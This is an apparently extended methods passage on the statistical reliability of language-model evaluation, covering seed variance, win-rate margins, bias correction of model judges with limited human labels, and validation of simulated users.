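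The best evidence on how much seeds matter comes from research on mathematics, not preferences. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 seeds each. On AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 questions, the same trained model's accuracy varied by up to 15 points depending on the seed used for the test.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions, with ten seeds on the smallest tests. The paper on OpenRS, a family of small models trained with reinforcement learning, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. In the retest, the OpenRS models showed no significant gain over their starting model, which averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024. The three OpenRS models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%.

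The starting model's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. If the same model were tested twice, with a different seed each time, the two scores would differ by more than 6.8 points about a third of the time. A comparison based on one seed can therefore easily show a large gain when the model hasn't improved.

Some results held up. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, reached 37.0% and improved on other tests. Most of the gains from fine-tuning on written-out reasoning also held up.

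Changing the temperature also shifted accuracy by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters shifted it by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another, but with 30 questions and three seeds, that gap is only four answers out of 90.

These figures don't carry over directly to preference research, which usually uses hundreds of prompts and has no answer key. But Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded finished models and repeated only the test, which is the easiest part of an experiment to repeat, and some of the reported gains still disappeared.

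### What 805 prompts can settle

Preference tests are larger, but the differences between methods are often small. If a method's true win rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the measured win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

for a win rate near 50% on AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions.

Suppose that one method wins 50% of its comparisons with Davinci003 and another wins 48%. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single win rate, or 2.5 points. Two equally good methods would show a gap of at least 2 points about 42% of the time. The gap would have to reach about 4.9 points to pass the usual 95% test. Lowering that threshold to 2 points would take about 4,800 prompts.

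By this standard, the order of neighbouring methods in AlpacaFarm is uncertain. In simulation, PPO led best-of-1024 by 1.8 points, and best-of-1024 led expert iteration by 3.1. With human labels, the gaps were 4.4 and 5.0 points, of which only the second exceeds the margin, and only slightly. A new run could therefore rank best-of-1024 above PPO without contradicting the original study. PPO's lead over fine-tuning on the chosen answers was far outside the margin both in simulation and with human labels.

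The methods all answered the same prompts, so researchers can measure the gap between two of them more precisely by comparing them prompt by prompt. Only prompts where one method beats Davinci003 and the other loses affect the gap. If these make up a share $d$ of the $n$ prompts, the standard error of a small gap is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. This is 1.6 points at $d = 20\%$, which leaves a 2-point gap inconclusive, and 0.8 points at $d = 5\%$, which would make the same gap fairly convincing. Readers can't do this calculation from published win rates because it needs the result for every prompt.

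None of these margins include variation between training runs. Suppose that repeated runs of each method have a standard deviation of 2 points, a figure chosen only for illustration. The standard error for one method then becomes

$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

and an unpaired gap would have to reach about 7.4 points. More prompts reduce only the first term. Even with unlimited prompts, a comparison of one run with one other would need a gap of about 5.5 points. Real variation may be larger still, since Bao and colleagues saw a spread of 6.1 points over three runs of one configuration.

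### What to publish

A laboratory that wants to rerun a preference experiment needs:

- The exact weights of every open model, and the dated version of every hosted one, with the dates of use. "GPT-4" or "Llama 3" is not enough.
- The chat template, which is the text and markers that the software puts around each message. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse without theirs.
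- Every prompt for the simulated users, annotators and judges, word for word. Researchers should keep these in their own files, because OpenAI, for one, is closing the service that stores reusable prompts on 30 November 2026.
- The sampling settings for each model, including temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
- The seeds for training and testing, the number of runs and the result of each run, including those that failed.
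- The training code, software versions and hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues released their code in a container, a package that also fixes the software around it, and ran it on machines that anyone can rent.
- All the conversations, answers and labels, with the order in which the judge saw each pair.

The logs are the most valuable item when the experiment used hosted models, because they still exist after the model is gone. They also let another group give the stored answers to a different judge and see whether the same method wins, without training anything.

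Simulated conversations are easier to share than real ones because they contain no customer's private information. Dubois and colleagues tested AlpacaFarm's ranking on 200 requests from real users of a public demo, and it agreed closely with the ranking on their 805 instructions. The demo's terms of use prevented them from publishing the requests, so nobody else can repeat that check.

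## How many human judgements are still needed?

Model judges are too biased to replace people, but they can make a small set of human labels more informative. In a typical case, 200 human labels combined with 10,000 from a judge are about as informative as 300 human labels. When the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, using human labels to correct its bias can at most double how informative those labels are. The gain tends to be smaller for conversations, because a person and a simulated user lead the conversation differently even when given the same task.

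### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a judge compares DPO with PPO on 10,000 prompts and prefers DPO's answer 58% of the time. On another 200 prompts from the same source, the judge prefers DPO's answer 57% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time. The judge seems to overrate DPO by 5 points, so the corrected win rate is 53%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to put a valid margin of error on such a figure. Their estimate of an average is

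$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the judge's label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The $N$ items $\tilde x_i$ have only the judge's label, while the $n$ items $x_i$ also have a human label $y_i$. However bad the judge is, its average error enters through the first sum and drops out through the second. The variance of the estimate is

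$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{y-f}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the judge's labels and $\sigma_{y-f}^2$ is the variance of the human-minus-judge difference.

People must label a random sample of all the items. The judge's labels must also be independent of the human data, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. A researcher who chose the judge's prompt because it agreed best with those 200 labels needs new human labels for the correction.

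### Two hundred labels, worked through

Suppose people would say yes to half of all items, and the judge matches their answers on 80% of them. Its errors are evenly split between wrong yeses and wrong noes.

1. A human label has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the average of 200 human labels has a variance of $0.25/200 = 0.00125$.
2. The human-minus-judge difference is 0 on 80% of items, 1 on 10% and −1 on 10%. Its mean is zero and its variance is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$.
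3. The judge also says yes half the time, so its labels have a variance of 0.25. The corrected estimate has a variance of $0.25/10{,}000 + 0.2/200 = 0.001025$.
4. Human labels alone would reach that variance with $0.25/0.001025 \approx 244$ of them.

Ten thousand judge labels have therefore replaced only 44 human ones. The plain correction saves so few because it gives the judge's labels too much weight. People answer yes 80% of the time when this judge's label is yes, and 20% of the time when it is no. The judge's label therefore changes the chance of a human yes by 60 percentage points, but the formula treats the change as 100.

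Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the judge an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\right), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, people and the judge both say yes on 40% of items, so the covariance is $0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. The best weight is $0.15/(1.02 \times 0.25) \approx 0.59$, and the variance becomes

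$$\frac{0.25}{200} - \frac{0.15^2}{200 \times 1.02 \times 0.25} \approx 0.00125 - 0.00044 = 0.00081$$

The tuned correction makes the estimate about as precise as 309 human labels would. The 95% margin of error is 6.9 points with human labels alone, 6.3 with the plain correction and 5.6 with the tuned one. The judge's 10,000 labels alone would give a margin of only 1 point, but the estimate could be biased.

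The gain depends heavily on how often the judge agrees with people. The same calculation at other rates gives:

| Judge's agreement with people | Worth of 200 human labels, plain correction | Worth with tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 145 | 222 |
| 80% | 244 | 309 |
| 90% | 476 | 537 |
| 95% | 909 | 971 |

At 66% agreement, about the rate at which AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers matched a majority of their colleagues, the plain correction is worse than discarding the judge's labels. Tuning the weight removes that risk, but the judge's labels then add only about 11%.

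More judge labels hardly help. An unlimited supply from the 80% judge would make the 200 human labels as informative as 312, instead of 309. Adding judges also helps little, because their errors are correlated. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes instead of one raised a small Qwen model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

#### One correction per method

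A judge may overrate DPO's answers by 5 points and PPO's by 1, so each method needs its own human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports uncorrected comparisons that were correct only because the judge's errors on the two models happened to cancel out. Applying one shared estimate of the judge's errors to both models substantially exaggerated some differences.

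That paper also tests a second correction, which uses the judge's two error rates. Suppose human labels show that a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and that it passes 60% of a model's answers overall. The true share of good answers is then $(0.60 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30) = 50\%$. This estimate is unreliable with a poor judge, because the denominator approaches zero as the judge's accuracy approaches chance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a judge near chance needs a much larger human sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows the error rates to differ between groups of answers.

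All these methods correct an average without changing the individual labels. They can make a measured win rate trustworthy but can't correct the labels in 10,000 simulated preference pairs that a policy has already learned from.

### The factor-of-two limit

A judge that is weaker than the models it evaluates can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80% of a set of yes/no questions right. Model A gets those right plus another 5% of the set, and model B gets them right plus another 10%. Whenever a model is wrong, the judge is wrong too, and since there are only two possible answers, they give the same one. The judge therefore agrees with A on 95% of the questions and with B on 90%, so it scores A higher even though B is more accurate.

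Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved the general form of this reversal and then asked how much correction could recover. They first show that no unbiased method can multiply the value of human labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge scores. The tuned correction comes as close to this as any method can. They then show that if the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The value of the human labels can then at most double.

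The reason becomes clear from four shares of the model's answers: good ones that the judge passes ($a$), good ones that it fails ($b$), bad ones that it passes ($c$) and bad ones that it fails ($d$). The judge's agreement rate is $a + d$ and the model's score is $a + b$. If the agreement rate is no higher than the score, then $d \le b$, so at least half of the answers the judge fails are actually good. When the judge's scores correlate positively with the true ones, it follows that

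$$\rho^2 = \frac{(ad-bc)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)} \le \frac{a^2d^2}{a \cdot d \cdot a \cdot 2d} = \frac12$$

For example, suppose a model's answers are good 90% of the time and a judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time. Even if the judge catches every bad answer, it must also fail an equal number of good ones. Then $\rho^2 \approx 0.44$, and 200 human labels are as useful as 360 would be without the judge. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with the truth 90% of the time but would add no information, so a high agreement rate alone is weak evidence of how many labels a judge can save.

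The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The true score is yes or no. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for the tuned correction.
- The researcher chooses the items for human labelling at random and wants an unbiased estimate.
- The correction uses the scores alone, without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, which is what makes the judge's agreement rate comparable with the model's score.

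These conditions are common when evaluating frontier models. A new model is worth evaluating because it may be better than existing ones, but those are the only judges available.

Gains were limited in the experiments as well as in theory. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best possible gain was below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far smaller. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped a little. Dorner and colleagues also cite earlier applications in which the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

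A more accurate judge can raise the limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Some answers are much easier to check than to produce, and a specialised judge may be better at checking than any general model.

#### Preferences are a different case

The theorem often doesn't cover win rates, because two well-matched methods each win about half their comparisons and a useful judge's agreement rate will be above that score. This is true of the 80% judge in the worked example. In such cases only the more general ceiling of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ applies, where $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1 if wins are evenly split and errors are balanced. Doubling the value of human labels would then take an agreement rate of about 85%.

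People rarely agree that often about preferences. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 matched experts about 85% of the time, and the gain came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. A factor of two is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for preference research too, though for a different reason.

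Confirming a two-point gap takes 4,800 human-labelled prompts per method. Adding unlimited labels from a model judge that agrees with humans 80% of the time would reduce that number to about 3,100, and a judge that agrees 66% of the time would reduce it to about 4,300.

### May a model replace an annotator?

An alternative to correcting the judge is to test whether it is good enough to replace an annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Calderon, Reichart and Dror, requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well the model and that person match the remaining people.

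Suppose three experts label 100 pairs of answers. The test compares the model with the first expert by how well each matches the other two. The model does at least as well as the expert on 80 pairs, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 85. These figures add up to more than 100 because ties count for both. The expert is 5 points ahead, but the test allows the model to trail by a margin $\varepsilon$ because its labels are much cheaper. The recommended margin is 20 points against experts, 15 against skilled annotators and 10 against crowdworkers.

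The researcher then uses a t-test to check whether the true gap is smaller than the margin. Here, the result depends on the margin chosen, since the model passes with a margin of 20 points but fails with one of 10. The researcher repeats the test for each expert, correcting for multiple tests, and may use the model if it passes against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset most like preference research. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the majority on 68% of items, while the experts matched one another on 66%. This failure is weak evidence against the model because the test had little power, with only 120 items and about two experts on each. Newer judges have done well on other tasks, such as *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of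 law exams on which Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against every human annotator.

Human labels are still needed when a model passes the test. If one of 16 crowdworkers overrates long answers, the other 15 dilute the error, but if a model with the same bias replaces all 16, the error affects every label. The test can miss this because it compares the model with one person at a time, so human labels are needed to correct the model's average.

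### From labels to conversations

When the judge rates single answers, people can label exactly the same text, and their labels remain useful for testing other judges. Conversations don't provide a fixed text like this. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recorded session can't supply the right replies to a new assistant.

The correction can still work if the unit is the task instead of the message. People attempt a random sample of the tasks with an assistant, simulated users attempt all of them, and the researcher compares the outcomes. But two conversations about the same task may end differently by chance, which weakens the correlation between human and simulated outcomes.

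Chance in the outcome of each conversation limits how much even a perfect simulator can help. Suppose half the tasks succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whether the user is a person or simulated. If the simulator attempts each task once, its outcomes have a correlation of 0.36 with people's, and the tuned correction improves precision only as much as 15% more human conversations would. Averaging many simulated attempts at each task raises that figure to 56%. The remaining variation comes from chance in the human conversations, which no simulator can remove.

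Each new assistant also needs new human conversations, because the simulator may favour one assistant over another. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether existing checks would detect such faults. They introduced ten faults into simulated users, for instance by changing their goals, making them stop early or telling them to approve broken work. Three published sets of checks each caught five or six of the ten faults. All three missed simulated users told to favour one assistant, even though this changed the assistants' ranks.

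The team's own checks caught all ten faults, but the team also chose those faults, so the checks might miss others. When the team compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, the one that ranked assistants best wasn't the one that behaved most like real users.

### Simulate widely, then repeat a sample with people

A practical design is to run every comparison in simulation and repeat some of them with people. Suh and colleagues did something similar when they tested many assistants automatically and three of them with human participants. Simulation results can help researchers choose which methods to test with people, but they should also include a method that did badly in simulation. Otherwise they can't tell whether a good method scored badly in simulation, which is still unknown for two of AlpacaFarm's methods.

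The human sample should be *stratified*, meaning that the researcher divides the tasks into groups and draws at random from each. Useful groups might be simple requests and complaints, or speakers of different dialects. The researcher should choose the tasks before seeing the simulated results, since picking the odd-looking ones would bias the correction. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of all tasks, the estimate is

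$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h \hat\theta_h$$

where $\hat\theta_h$ is the corrected average for that group. The most precise way to divide a fixed number of human conversations is in proportion to $W_h \sigma_h$. Here $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation that remains in people's outcomes after the simulation has explained what it can.

Suppose simple requests make up 70% of tasks with $\sigma = 0.25$, and complaints make up 30% with $\sigma = 0.45$. The products of share and $\sigma$ are 0.175 and 0.135, so complaints should get about 131 of 300 human conversations instead of 90. For the same overall precision, this split needs only about 8% fewer conversations than a proportional one, but it gives a more precise estimate for complaints, where the simulator is least reliable.

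With these made-up figures, 300 human conversations per assistant give a margin of about 5 points on the gap between two assistants. A margin of 2 points would take about 1,850 per assistant. If the true gap equals the margin, the result would be statistically significant only half the time. Raising that to 80% takes roughly twice as many conversations.

Nobody seems to have published a general figure for how large the human part must be. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call for human validation of simulators and needed 451 people to cover 165 tasks with one agent. The number needed depends on the size of the gap and on how well the simulator predicts people's outcomes on those tasks. A pilot with about 50 human conversations in each group would give a rough value of $\sigma_h$, from which a researcher can calculate the rest.
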